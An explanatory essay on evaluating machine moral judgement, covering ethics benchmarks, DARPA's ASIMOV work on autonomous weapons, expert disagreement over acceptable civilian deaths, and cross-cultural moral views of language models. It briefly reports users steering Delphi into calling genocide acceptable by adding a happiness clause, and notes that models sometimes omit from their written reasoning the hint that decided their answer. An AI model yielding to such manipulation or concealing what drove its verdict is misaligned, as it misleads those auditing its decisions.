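Software that learns moral judgement from examples needs many cases with answers attached. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues assembled more than 130,000 for ETHICS, the benchmark introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). It covers justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. Online workers wrote most of the short scenarios, other workers labelled them, and the researchers discarded those on which the labellers disagreed too much. They took longer stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and kept only those on which at least 95% of voters agreed.

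The best model tested averaged 71% on the ordinary test and 48% on a harder one made of items that had fooled other models. On three of the five parts, a model scored only if it got a whole group of related items right, so random guessing would have averaged about 24%. These models are long out of date, but the filtering matters more because it removed the disputed cases. Even a perfect score would show only that a system agrees with people where they already agree with one another, and the word "excessive" is hard to apply in the cases where they don't.

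In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million moral judgements from several data sets, including ETHICS. The public could type in any situation for it to judge. Human raters agreed with 92.1% of its answers, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, a general-purpose model, without special training. Delphi could follow some changes of context without programmers writing rules for them. It disapproved of killing a bear, accepted killing one to save a child, and disapproved of killing one to please a child.

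Users soon found phrasings that made Delphi give bad answers. It could rate even genocide as acceptable if the user added that it would make everybody happy. A written rule against genocide would have held despite that addition. Delphi also had no single faulty line that someone could find and fix.

Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected to the whole approach in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), mainly because Delphi's makers averaged some people's opinions and presented the result as a statement of what is right. If 55 of 100 people accept the strike beside the clinic and 45 condemn it, a system trained on the majority label learns "acceptable", just as it would if 98 people accepted it. The label leaves out the minority's view and the reasons on both sides. Delphi's makers said that they were describing people's judgements, not prescribing any, and they put warnings on the website. But readers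 will take "it's wrong" as a verdict, and a targeting system would have to use it as one.

An army could avoid some of this by collecting judgements from military lawyers and recording how much they disagreed, but it would still have to decide whose judgements to collect.

### Marking the reasoning as well as the verdict

Newer tests try to find out how a model reaches its answer. For *MoReBench* (2025), Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues had experts in moral philosophy write more than 23,000 marking criteria for 1,000 scenarios in which an AI either advises someone or has to act by itself. The criteria include whether the model identified who would be affected, weighed the considerations and gave usable advice. Two models can recommend different actions and both score well.

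Models met roughly four-fifths of the criteria about avoiding harmful outcomes but fewer than half of those about reasoning logically. Larger models were not reliably better, and scores on mathematics and coding tests did not predict how well models met these criteria. In a further 150 cases, models had to reason within one of five ethical theories, and they tended to do better with utilitarian and Kantian reasoning than with the others. The models date from 2025, so the figures may have changed a good deal, but the gap between safe answers and sound reasoning is a reason not to infer one from the other.

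This sort of marking suits an auditor, who also has to examine reasoning in cases with more than one acceptable verdict. Its weakness is that it assesses only the written reasoning, from which models sometimes omit a hint that determined their answer. A fluent paragraph about civilians could earn full marks without having influenced the recommendation.

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), by a Google DeepMind team led by Julia Haas, distinguishes moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. A model trained on enormous amounts of text may only repeat what people have said about similar cases. The paper therefore recommends testing models on cases that resemble familiar ones but differ in morally relevant ways. In one, a man donates sperm so that his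 son can have a child. A model that relies on surface similarities might object to incest, although no incest is involved.

The opposite test is to change something that should not matter. Vera Demberg and colleagues at Saarland University found that models often reversed their choice in a moral dilemma when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". A model this sensitive to labels would be unreliable for judging a military strike.

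The roadmap proposes research and reports no scores. Testers could apply its method to targeting software fairly easily. They could check that the recommendation changes when they move the clinic a kilometre away but not when they rename the village.

### ASIMOV and the measurement of ethical difficulty

DARPA has started a programme called ASIMOV, after the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose stories are full of robots that go wrong while obeying simple laws. Under its call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), contractors are to develop a benchmark that rates how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to act in it. The programme does not build weapons.

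The Pentagon's five principles for AI are that it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. One method for testing a weapon against them breaks each principle into smaller parts until it reaches "observables", things a computer can record in a simulation, such as whether the weapon identified the target or checked a list of forbidden sites. The weapon's software needs "test ports" that expose its intermediate steps, so a completely opaque system would not qualify. Scores then add up to readiness levels, modelled on the scale engineers use for new technology.

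DARPA set targets for the benchmark itself. Coverage, the share of scenarios it can assess properly, was to reach 80% in the first year and 95% in the second. Repeatability, the share of slightly varied trials in which it gives the correct level, was to rise from 68% to 95%. These are sensible requirements for a measuring instrument, but someone has to decide what the correct level is, and people may not agree on it in close moral cases.

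*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that illustrates such a measurement. It probably came out of DARPA's ASIMOV programme, because it shares ASIMOV's vocabulary and Kitware, one of DARPA's contractors, helped to build it. *REBAR* breaks the five principles into 135 observables and runs thousands of variations of a scenario in a realistic simulator. Diller, Barnes and colleagues tried it on a drone that searches for objects such as a mobile radar and reports them.

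In Diller and colleagues' worked example, the observable is recognising vehicles, and its "ethical difficulty" depends on the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude. Each factor gets a rating up to 100, and the scenario takes the lowest of them. A flight in thick fog at noon therefore counts as easy, because the light is good. They chose the lowest rating so that a weapon could not earn a high certificate from a test that was hard in only one respect. The larger problem is that difficulty in seeing is different from difficulty in deciding. The clinic case would be just as difficult on a clear day. Other factors, such as the number of bystanders, are closer to the moral question, and users can change the rating tables.

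The score can also mislead a buyer who ignores the confidence figure, because a weapon can score higher by failing an observable. Suppose a weapon faces three observables with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50. If it passes all three, it scores 30, the lowest difficulty, with 100% confidence. If it fails only the easiest, that observable is dropped from the calculation, so the score rises to 50 and the confidence falls to about 67%. The two runs average a score of 40 with 83% confidence.

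Combining different ethical measures is another difficulty. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) propose having a computer run very many simulated operations and give a commander the few best options. Nobody can weigh civilian harm against risk to troops in every run, so the computer sets the weights. Akay and colleagues assume that people have already found good measures of both. They work at the University of New South Wales, which also has an ASIMOV contract, though their paper may not be part of it.

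Their idea is that a measure deserves more weight if it helps to tell options apart. If casualties are high whatever the commander does, casualties should count for less. This makes sense as a way to choose between options, but it could hide the fact that every option is terrible. They also state that a measure should not get a high weight if it varies by a similar amount under every option. The first of their formulas seems to do the reverse. For each measure *r* it calculates

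$$E(r) = -\sum_{i} p(i,r)\,\log_2 p(i,r)$$

where *p(i,r)* is option *i*'s share of the measure's total variance, and weights are proportional to *E*. Take two options. If civilian harm varies equally under both, the shares are 0.5 and 0.5 and *E* is 1. If risk to troops has shares of 0.9 and 0.1, *E* is about 0.47. Civilian harm gets 68% of the weight and risk to troops 32%, although by their own principle it should be the other way round. The mistake is easy to find because the formula is on the page, and an auditor would have little chance of spotting the same thing inside a trained network.

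In December 2024 DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts for its ASIMOV programme, including awards to Kitware, Lockheed Martin and RTX. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". DARPA planned two one-year phases, so the work should be finishing around the end of 2026 if the second went ahead. DARPA's *ASIMOV*, the programme's public page, lists aims but no results. Even a successful benchmark would be a tool for testing weapons before they enter service, and DARPA does not intend it as a formal standard.

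### Traceable rules and flexible judgements

Suppose that a weapon has made a choice that an auditor thinks wrong. What the auditor can do next depends on how its makers gave it a standard:

| | Written rules | Learned judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause | Read which rule allowed or blocked the shot | Change details of the case, run the software again and infer what it responded to |
| Correcting it | Edit the rule and check for conflicts with others | Retrain the software and test it again, since other answers may change |
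| A case nobody foresaw | The rule applies anyway, or no rule applies | The software answers according to its resemblance to past cases |
| Who set the standard | The people who wrote the rules | The people who labelled the examples, and those who chose and filtered them |

Rules can fail in situations they weren't written for, but those failures are easy to trace. Judgement learned from examples copes better with variety, though its failures can be baffling. For decisions to kill, there is a good case for accepting rules that sometimes block a justified attack. Blocking one can lead to soldiers' deaths, but a commander can often find another way to deal with the target, whereas nobody can reverse a wrongful strike.

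Engineers can also combine written rules with learning from examples. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes using a language model to improve robots' written rules. The model invents a situation in which following a rule would be a mistake, then amends the rule to cover it. People can still read the resulting rules. McDowell would expect such situations never to run out. Each amendment also introduces the model's moral judgements, which no legislature or army has approved.

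A more modest way to combine rules with learning is to use software to find what must not be attacked. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022) examines Athena AI, an Australian product that identifies people and objects protected by law and leaves the decision to an operator. The rule against attacking them is simple, and the learned part of the system is used to recognise them.

Any modern version of Arkin's governor would have the same division. The condition "target within proximity of a cultural landmark" is a rule, but trained software would have to recognise the landmark in a camera image. If the software mistook a mosque for a warehouse, an investigator could see from the log exactly which rule applied, but would again have to rely on the heatmaps to trace the mistake.

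## How far do people disagree about killing in war?

An army that fills in a table of acceptable civilian harm, or trains software on people's judgements, has to decide whose judgements to use. The further apart people's views are, the more this decision matters. Psychologists have collected millions of answers about imaginary accidents, but they have much less evidence about attacks in war.

### Cars with failed brakes and runaway trolleys

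The Moral Machine is a website, opened in 2016, where visitors decide whether a driverless car with failed brakes should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues gathered 39.6 million of these choices from 233 countries and territories for *The Moral Machine Experiment*. The groups varied in nine ways, including their size, age, sex and social status, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

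Participants most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones, so people choosing between the two spared the young about three times in four. They also favoured athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, though less strongly.

Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 participants and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists mainly of Latin America and places with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Most such differences were in the strength of a preference, not its direction. Some were correlated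 with features of the countries. For example, people in more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more, with a correlation of 0.41, where 1 would be a perfect match.

The participants had chosen to play an online game, so they do not represent their countries. A difference between Japan and Brazil might partly reflect which Japanese and Brazilians visit such websites. Awad and colleagues reply that people in countries culturally closer to the United States also gave answers more similar to Americans' (a correlation of 0.49), which would be unlikely if the differences were only noise. This is a fair reason to believe the differences are real, though it doesn't show how large they would be in representative samples.

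The same website offered an older set of puzzles, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone intervenes. In Switch, a man can divert it to a track where it will kill one worker. In Loop, the diverted trolley also kills one worker, but that worker's body stops it from reaching the five. In Footbridge, the man has to push someone off a bridge to block the trolley. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analysed the answers of 70,000 people. On average across countries, 81% would sacrifice one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge.

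The ordering was the same in all 42 countries, but approval rates varied a good deal. Chinese and Japanese participants were much less willing to sacrifice anyone than Americans were. But comparing only these countries exaggerates the gap between East and West, because the United States is among the most willing Western countries and China and Japan are among the least willing Eastern ones. Approval was also lower where people find it hard to replace their friends and partners. Awad and colleagues suspect that people there avoid views that might make them look untrustworthy. This sample was self-selected too, and about a third of the participants were young, college-educated men.

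### Moral rules in sixty societies

Anthropologists have also looked for agreement in accounts of how societies live. Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched the records of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, bravery, respect for superiors, dividing things fairly and respecting property. *Trust and Cooperation* reports that people regarded these behaviours as good wherever the records mentioned their moral standing. The one exception in 962 passages came from a Pacific island society where people admired a man who stole openly because it showed that he feared nobody.

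This is impressive evidence that some moral rules are very widespread. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* points out that the list omits rules based on disgust, such as those about purity. The lack of any rule protecting strangers is a more serious omission for war, because a society could follow every rule on the list and still give no weight to enemy civilians. Two of the seven rules, group loyalty and bravery, can also be reasons to kill outsiders.

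In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) studied this tendency more directly, in five small-scale societies and two large ones. They found substantial evidence that people condemn a wrong less when it happened far away or long ago, or when a local authority approves of it. An air strike abroad is usually far from the attacker's public and has official approval.

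### What the dilemmas leave out

In the Switch trolley case, the worker's death is a side effect of saving the five, while in Footbridge the man's death is the means of saving them. IHL likewise allows some attacks that kill civilians as a side effect but none that target them. People in all 42 countries were more willing to accept a death as a side effect than as a means, so this part of the law fits a very common intuition. But about half of the participants would push the man off the bridge, and the law would not let a commander kill a civilian to save five others.

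The footbridge case also requires physical force, which may be part of why people object to it. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues repeated the experiments in 45 countries for *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* and found that personal force made killing less acceptable in every group of cultures. A drone operator uses no such force, and may therefore feel less reluctance to kill than the facts warrant.

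But the dilemmas leave out most of what makes judgements in war difficult. Participants know who will die and who will live. They compare lives with lives, while a commander compares deaths with a military advantage that may never come. None of the characters is an enemy or belongs to the participant's own side. The Moral Machine also measured preferences that the law rejects, since IHL gives a homeless civilian the same protection as an executive. Awad and colleagues themselves say that policymakers need not adopt the public's preferences.

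Experiments with a more military setting show how much one of these omissions can matter. In five experiments, Danielson, Conway and Vonasch (2024) asked 2,204 people whether a pilot should bomb a dangerous enemy target if the bomb would also kill a bystander. Few approved when the bystander was an innocent civilian, but more than twice as many approved when nobody knew who the bystander was. By contrast, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires that a person whose status is in doubt be treated as a civilian.

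### How many civilian deaths experts would accept

Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime*, tested whether experts who apply the rule of proportionality to the same attack reach similar answers. Their participants were 289 academics who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. The academics worked in more than ten countries, and 46% were based in the United States. Of the academics, 70% said they were qualified to join an official investigation. The officers had served for 17 years on average, and most had combat experience.

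Everyone read about a war in which country B had invaded country A without justification in order to annex part of it. After two weeks of heavy losses, A has a chance to bomb one of two targets, and participants judged both:

- B's main military headquarters. Destroying it would have considerable strategic value, because it would damage B's ability to run the war.
- A fairly small air base. B uses it to attack A's forces but has two others.

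Both targets are next to a densely populated area, and A cannot get the same advantage with less harm. The opportunity will probably be gone tomorrow. Participants first said whether the target was legitimate, leaving the civilians aside. Those who said yes could then answer that A may attack only if no civilians die, that A may attack almost regardless of how many civilians die, or that A may attack if no more than a number they specified die. They could also say that they had no reasoned answer.

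Officers and academics mostly avoided the two extremes, while the public divided fairly evenly among the three answers. This suggests that the experts understood the rule. They then disagreed widely about the number:

| | Academics | Officers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters: median number of deaths allowed | 125 | 50 | 47.5 |
| Headquarters: range of the middle half of answers | 50–500 | 30–200 | 10–100 |
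| Air base: median number of deaths allowed | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Air base: range of the middle half of answers | 15–100 | 20–100 | 12–100 |

A quarter of the academics who gave a number for the headquarters would allow 50 deaths at most, and another quarter would allow 500 or more. Some officers gave far higher numbers, so the officers' average was 11,448 deaths, although half of them said 50 or fewer.

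Nationality made a large difference. For the headquarters, the middle half of the American officers' answers spanned 950 deaths, compared with 83 for the Israeli officers. The American officers also accepted more deaths. Among the academics, too, Americans accepted more deaths and disagreed more with one another than the rest did. But answers differed little between lawyers and philosophers, or between officers with and without combat experience.

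As a practical test, Statman and colleagues counted a group as in reasonable agreement if the spread of the middle half of its answers was no larger than its median. No group passed for either target. The academics from outside the United States came closest, with a spread 1.15 times their median for the headquarters, and the American officers were furthest away, at 5.43 times. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but a tenfold range would not look like agreement under a looser one either.

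Both expert groups allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as the rule requires, but the public did not reliably do so. The researchers also varied details that should not matter, such as the order of the targets, whether the attack was in the past or the future, and whether the text mentioned a figure of 30 deaths. These details influenced the academics and the public but had no detectable effect on the officers.

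In *Unreliable Protection*, the version of the study for an international law journal, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) conclude that the findings cast doubt on how well the rule protects civilians, even when armies try to follow it.

### Why the answers differ

Part of the spread may come from disagreement about facts. The text leaves out how many lives the attack on the headquarters would save and how much it would shorten the war. Two officers might both think it acceptable to kill one enemy civilian for every five people saved. If one expects the attack to save 500 people and the other expects 2,000, they will answer 100 and 400 despite holding the same moral view.

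Mordechai Kremnitzer, a legal scholar who comments on the results in the same report, names three causes of the disagreement: different estimates of the military advantage, the vagueness of the rule, and a real conflict of moral intuitions. He recommends stating the advantage in lives saved where possible. Researchers could separate the first cause from the other two by repeating the experiment with an expected number of lives saved in the text. If the answers varied much less, much of the original disagreement came from different estimates of the military advantage.

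Another limitation is that only 66 of the 289 academics and 99 of the 234 officers gave a figure for the headquarters. Perhaps those who did were unusually confident, and the others would have been more cautious. Many experts may also think that no number can answer the question, which would be a reason not to build one into a weapon.

The experiment also doesn't show how officers behave in a real war. Based on the results, the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* describes Israeli officers as less tolerant of civilian casualties than American officers. In 2024, however, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that, according to intelligence sources, Israeli officers in Gaza had permission to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant marked by Lavender. Israel's military disputed the report. If the report is accurate, officers accepted a number of civilian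 deaths for one junior militant that many participants in the experiment would have accepted only for an air base.

An earlier experiment suggests that political views still affect people's judgement after legal training. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mordechai Kremnitzer and Sharon Alon asked 331 legal experts about targeted killing. The experts' answers reflected both the facts of the case and whether they favoured the policy.

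### What the public thinks of the rules

ICRC surveys show that people agree in principle but disagree about particular practices. In 2016 the ICRC asked more than 17,000 people in 16 countries about attacks on fighters in populated towns that would kill many civilians. In the countries affected by war, 78% called such attacks wrong, compared with only 50% in Switzerland and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Apart from Switzerland, the more tolerant countries were those whose armies have the most power to carry out such attacks. Opinion also changes over time. In 1999, 66% said that nobody may torture a captured fighter for important military information, but in 2016 only 48% did.

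The ICRC followed this in 2019 with a survey of people in their twenties and early thirties in 16 countries and territories, and 84% of them said that using nuclear weapons is never acceptable. People seem to agree more about an extreme weapon than about an ordinary attack near a town.

Around the end of 2020, the polling company Ipsos asked people in 28 countries about the use of autonomous weapons and found that 61% opposed it and 21% supported it. In India, however, supporters outnumbered opponents. Two thirds of the opponents worried that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which opposes the weapons, paid for the poll, and it took place before most of the public had seen reports of such weapons in Ukraine.

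The opposition may also be less firm than it looks. In experiments published in 2016, Michael Horowitz found that Americans became significantly more supportive of developing autonomous weapons when they heard that other countries might develop them. A short poll question about a weapon in general cannot measure this effect.

### Disagreement, relativism and legitimacy

Surveys can establish that people disagree, but they cannot by themselves establish either of two further conclusions that people often draw from this evidence. The first is relativism, the view that a moral judgement is true or false only relative to the standards of some person or society, so that no further fact could show one side to be mistaken. The second is that nobody may legitimately impose a moral view on those who reject it.

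The argument from disagreement to relativism needs an extra premise:

1. Informed people disagree about how many civilian deaths are excessive.
2. If there were a fact about it, informed people would agree.

Therefore, there is no such fact.

Premise 2 is false as a general rule. Two analysts with the same satellite images may disagree about whether a building contains rockets, but the rockets are either there or not. People also disagree because they are biased or careless. If a passing mention of 30 deaths changes an academic's answer, that is a mistake by almost anyone's standards, including the academic's own.

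The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued more carefully in 1977 that moral disagreements are easier to explain if people's convictions come from their way of life than if they are mostly inaccurate perceptions of objective values. The difference between American and Israeli officers fits this quite well, since both groups learn the same rule in different armies. But Mackie offered this as the best explanation, not a proof, and here the two groups may instead have imagined different wars or estimated the value of a headquarters differently.

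Relativism also makes it hard to describe the disagreement it is meant to explain. If "excessive" means "excessive by my army's standards", an American officer who accepts 500 deaths and an Israeli officer who rejects them are both right, and neither contradicts the other. Yet if they sat on the same inquiry, they would surely think they disagreed about whether the deaths were excessive.

Even if relativism were true, it would not follow that armies should leave each other's standards alone. Bernard Williams criticised this inference in 1972, calling it "vulgar relativism". People who make it claim that right and wrong exist only relative to a society, and then that it is wrong for any society to interfere with another. The second claim is meant to apply to every society, which the first rules out. If a society's own standards favoured interference, a relativist would have to accept that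 interfering was right by those standards.

Being right about a moral question also doesn't give someone the authority to enforce the answer. A foreign government may be correct that a neighbour's army tolerates too many civilian deaths and still have no authority to put that army's generals on trial. Similarly, doctors may not perform an operation without the patient's consent, even when they know the patient needs it.

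Someone could argue for the claim about legitimacy from the principle that power over people must rest on grounds they could accept, some version of which many liberal philosophers hold. In war, this principle applies first to the attacker. The commander who bombs the headquarters imposes a view about acceptable deaths on the families next door, who never agreed to it. If outsiders decline to hold the army to any standard out of respect for moral diversity, the army's own standard still determines who dies. The principle therefore gives no special protection to the attacker's moral view.

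### The Geneva Conventions as a shared minimum

One reply to moral diversity is that states have already settled the basic questions. Nearly every state has joined the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, so an auditor who applies them is holding an army to rules its own government accepted, rather than imposing a foreign morality. The basic ideas are also not only Western or modern. Wright (2012), a US Army lawyer, opens an article on proportionality with an instruction attributed to Abu Bakr, the first caliph, that forbade his soldiers to kill women, children and old people.

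This reply answers the worry about legitimacy better than it answers relativism, since consent can give a rule authority without making it true. The reply is also weaker for some rules than for others. The 1949 conventions mainly protect people in enemy hands or out of the fight, such as prisoners and the wounded. The written rule of proportionality comes from Additional Protocol I of 1977, which the United States and Israel have not joined. But most lawyers, including those of both governments, accept proportionality as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

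The more difficult objection is that governments apply the same agreed words differently. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule* (2025) criticises Israeli experts for weighing civilian harm against "the survival of the state". The rule requires weighing the civilian harm from each attack against a concrete and direct advantage, such as destroying a tank. Weighing deaths against a nation's survival would make almost any number acceptable. Both sides cite the same rule, and the article also warns that an undefined word such as "excessive" is easy to exploit.

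Experts also have not settled what counts in a proportionality judgement. An ICRC expert meeting on proportionality included a session on whether protecting the attacker's own forces is relevant to the rule. In the clinic example, an army that counts its soldiers' safety as a military advantage could accept the strike and an army that excludes it could not, though both would say they had applied the rule.

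Armed forces can agree on a rule and still apply it differently. Gillard (2018) notes that proportionality applies to every attack, but that the information "reasonably available" to an attacker depends on its resources and time. A militia without drones and an air force with satellites can follow the same rule and check their targets very differently. This explains differences in precautions, but not why officers who read the same description gave answers ranging from dozens of deaths to many thousands.

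The shared minimum that remains is still useful. Most of the academics who gave a number for the headquarters would accept an attack likely to kill ten civilians and reject one likely to kill 5,000. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan suggest that the drafters of the protocol may have had only such extreme cases in mind when they chose the word "excessive". The standard of the reasonable military commander has a similar effect.

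People also agree on how commanders should reach a decision. Amichai Cohen, another legal scholar who responds to the experiment, thinks the rule was never meant to specify how many deaths are acceptable. He thinks it mainly requires care, which includes the usual precautions but also leaving the decision to whoever knows most about the likely effects and investigating afterwards. He adds that the few international convictions under the rule all involved a failure to take precautions, and that no court has convicted anyone merely because too many people died. Two auditors can therefore agree that nobody checked whether a target was a school, even if one would allow 50 deaths and the other 500.

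Careful procedure does not remove the need for a number, because some civilians may still be in danger after a commander has taken every precaution, and somebody has to decide whether to attack. *In Bello Proportionality*, a later philosophical article on the experiment, proposes approaching this decision through virtue ethics, which judges people by their character and not by a formula. That may describe a good commander well, but software cannot use it as a setting. If an army programmed a system to allow up to 100 civilian deaths in an attack on a headquarters, the limit would fall in the middle of the range over which the experts disagree. The army could not cite the Geneva Conventions as the source of that figure, and an auditor would have to ask who chose it.

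## Whose moral views do language models express?

If an army uses a language model to compare strikes, the model's recommendations will imply a limit on civilian deaths, even if the army never set one. That limit results from training on an enormous amount of text, not from a rule the model's developers wrote down. The only practical way to find out whose views it resembles is to ask the model questions that people have already answered and compare its answers with theirs.

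### Survey questions as prompts

The World Values Survey asks people in dozens of countries to rate acts such as divorce, taking a bribe and political violence from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) used these ratings to test whether models' outputs reflect what people in each country think. The researchers took pairs of English sentences such as "In the United States, abortion is always justifiable" and "In the United States, abortion is never justifiable", and calculated how much more probable a model made the first than the second. OpenAI does not release these probabilities for its chat models, so the researchers asked those models for a number instead.

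Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked a model 13 of the survey's questions without naming a country. They asked the questions in the languages that interviewers had used in each place, ten times each, and averaged the answers. For Switzerland, they weighted the German, French and Italian answers by the number of questionnaires in each language.

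A model could pass one of these tests and fail the other. It might correctly describe Egyptian views on divorce but still give a typically American answer when an Egyptian asks in Arabic whether divorce is justifiable. An officer who asks a model for a recommendation gets one based on the norms the model applies, which may differ from the norms it can describe.

Both groups of researchers then compare the model's numbers with national averages, usually by correlation. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, but it ignores a constant difference between them. If people rate bribery 2, the death penalty 4 and divorce 6, and a model answers 4, 6 and 8, the correlation is 1, although the model is two points more permissive on every question. Vicario and colleagues therefore also report the average distance between the answers.

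Mixing topics together can hide a model's failure to distinguish between countries. Suppose people in one country rate bribery 1.5 and divorce 5 on average, while people in another rate them 2.5 and 7. A model that answers 2 for bribery and 6 for divorce in both cases captures no difference between the countries. Its answers still have a correlation of 0.93 with the four averages, because both countries disapprove of bribery more than divorce.

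In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) tested whether models understate moral differences between countries by measuring how widely countries' scores vary. On a scale from −1 to 1, the variance was 0.075 in the World Values Survey but only 0.004 to 0.021 in the models' answers, so the models made countries look far more alike than they are. But these were very small or old models, such as GPT-2, and the result may not hold for current ones.

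The survey figures are imperfect too. Both studies replaced "don't know" and missing answers with 0 before averaging, even though the scale starts at 1. If a tenth of the people surveyed in a country don't answer and the rest average 5, the country's figure falls to 4.5, which makes the country look stricter than it is. National averages also hide disagreement within a country.

Questionnaires about personal values raise another problem, because it is not obvious what it means for a moral statement to describe a piece of software. In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) gave four models a questionnaire in eight languages that asks how well moral statements describe the respondent, and found that the answers varied considerably with the language.

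### Dilemmas in 107 languages

Dilemmas avoid that problem by asking for a choice. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, turned the Moral Machine's accidents into 460 short texts, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, and gave them to 19 models with the two options in both orders. For each of six comparisons, such as young against old, they recorded how often the model spared the first group. The distance from human answers is

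$$\text{misalignment} = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{6}(h_k - m_k)^2}$$

where *h* is the share of people who spare the first group in comparison *k*, and *m* is the model's share. The score is 0 for a perfect match and about 2.45 at worst.

Only three models, all versions of Meta's Llama 3 or 3.1, scored below 0.6, the score a model would get if it differed from people by about 25 percentage points on every comparison. GPT-4o mini did worst, largely because it made nearly the same choice every time; for example, it always spared humans over pets. Its poor result is partly due to how the score is calculated. If three in four people spare the young and a model always does, the model is 25 points off even though it sides with the majority in every case.

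Most models gave noticeably different answers in different languages, but the differences did not follow the speakers' cultures. For Llama 3.1 70B, the model whose answers were closest to people's, English, Finnish and Chinese were in one group of languages with similar answers, and Hungarian, Kazakh and Uyghur were in another. These groups do not resemble the Western, Eastern and Southern clusters in the human data. Vicario and colleagues also found that answers varied by language in a way that did not match language families.

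Some of the variation may be little more than sensitivity to wording. Jin and colleagues tested two of the models on five phrasings of the dilemmas in 14 languages. In 75.9% of cases, at least four of the five versions led to the same choice, compared with the 37.5% expected from random choices. In the other quarter or so, the choice depended much more on the phrasing. A study that uses only one translation per language cannot show whether the language or the phrasing changed the answer.

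The researchers found no general penalty for less widely spoken languages. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.37 in Luxembourgish and 0.58 in English. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *One Model, Many Morals*. They translated the ETHICS benchmark and a smaller set of cases about breaking rules into Chinese, German, Hindi, Spanish and Urdu, and tested seven open models. The models generally did best in English and worst in Hindi and Urdu, where they also failed more often to answer in the requested format.

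The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Jin and colleagues compared models with the preferences of people in countries where each language is spoken. Farid and colleagues scored answers in every language against labels from the English originals, so an answer that most Urdu speakers would accept could count as a mistake. They acknowledge that they had no human answers in the other languages. Their models were also small, with between 3 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the poor results in Urdu may partly reflect the models' weak grasp of the language.

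The models' explanations also differed by language. Those in Hindi and Urdu appealed more to duty and divine command, while those in English and Spanish appealed more to consequences and social agreement. Farid and colleagues used another language model to classify the explanations, so its own biases may have influenced the result.

### Whether newer models come closer

Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues tested about 20 models of different ages. Besides the World Values Survey, they used a 2013 survey by the Pew Research Center that covers eight moral topics in 39 countries. Some of the correlations were:

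| Model | World Values Survey | Pew |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest version | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 70B | −0.33 | −0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47 | 0.68 |

OpenAI's chat models did better than most other models, but GPT-4o did not clearly improve on GPT-3.5. GPT-2 also beat a Llama model several hundred times its size. Some of OpenAI's advantage may come from the method, since asking a chat model for a number is a different test from comparing the probabilities of sentences.

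None of these studies compares a model from 2026 with survey data, so they cannot show whether today's models do better. Vicario and colleagues published in 2026 but tested only GPT-4o mini, which came out in 2024. Jin and colleagues' models date from 2024 or earlier, and Farid and colleagues' from early 2025 at the latest.

### Does one morality spread everywhere?

Vicario and colleagues asked whether a multilingual model expresses the same moral views in every language. They compared Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries with the rest. GPT-4o mini's answers matched people's survey responses most closely in English-speaking and Western European countries. The differences between the two groups of countries were smaller in the model's answers than in the surveys, while differences within each group were about the same or slightly larger.

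The model condemned bribery, tax cheating and fare dodging almost completely in every language, more strictly than people do. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers stayed within the range typical of Western countries. The paper is inconsistent about how these answers compare with views outside the West. It describes the model as stricter than people there, but also as having moved towards Western values, which are more permissive.

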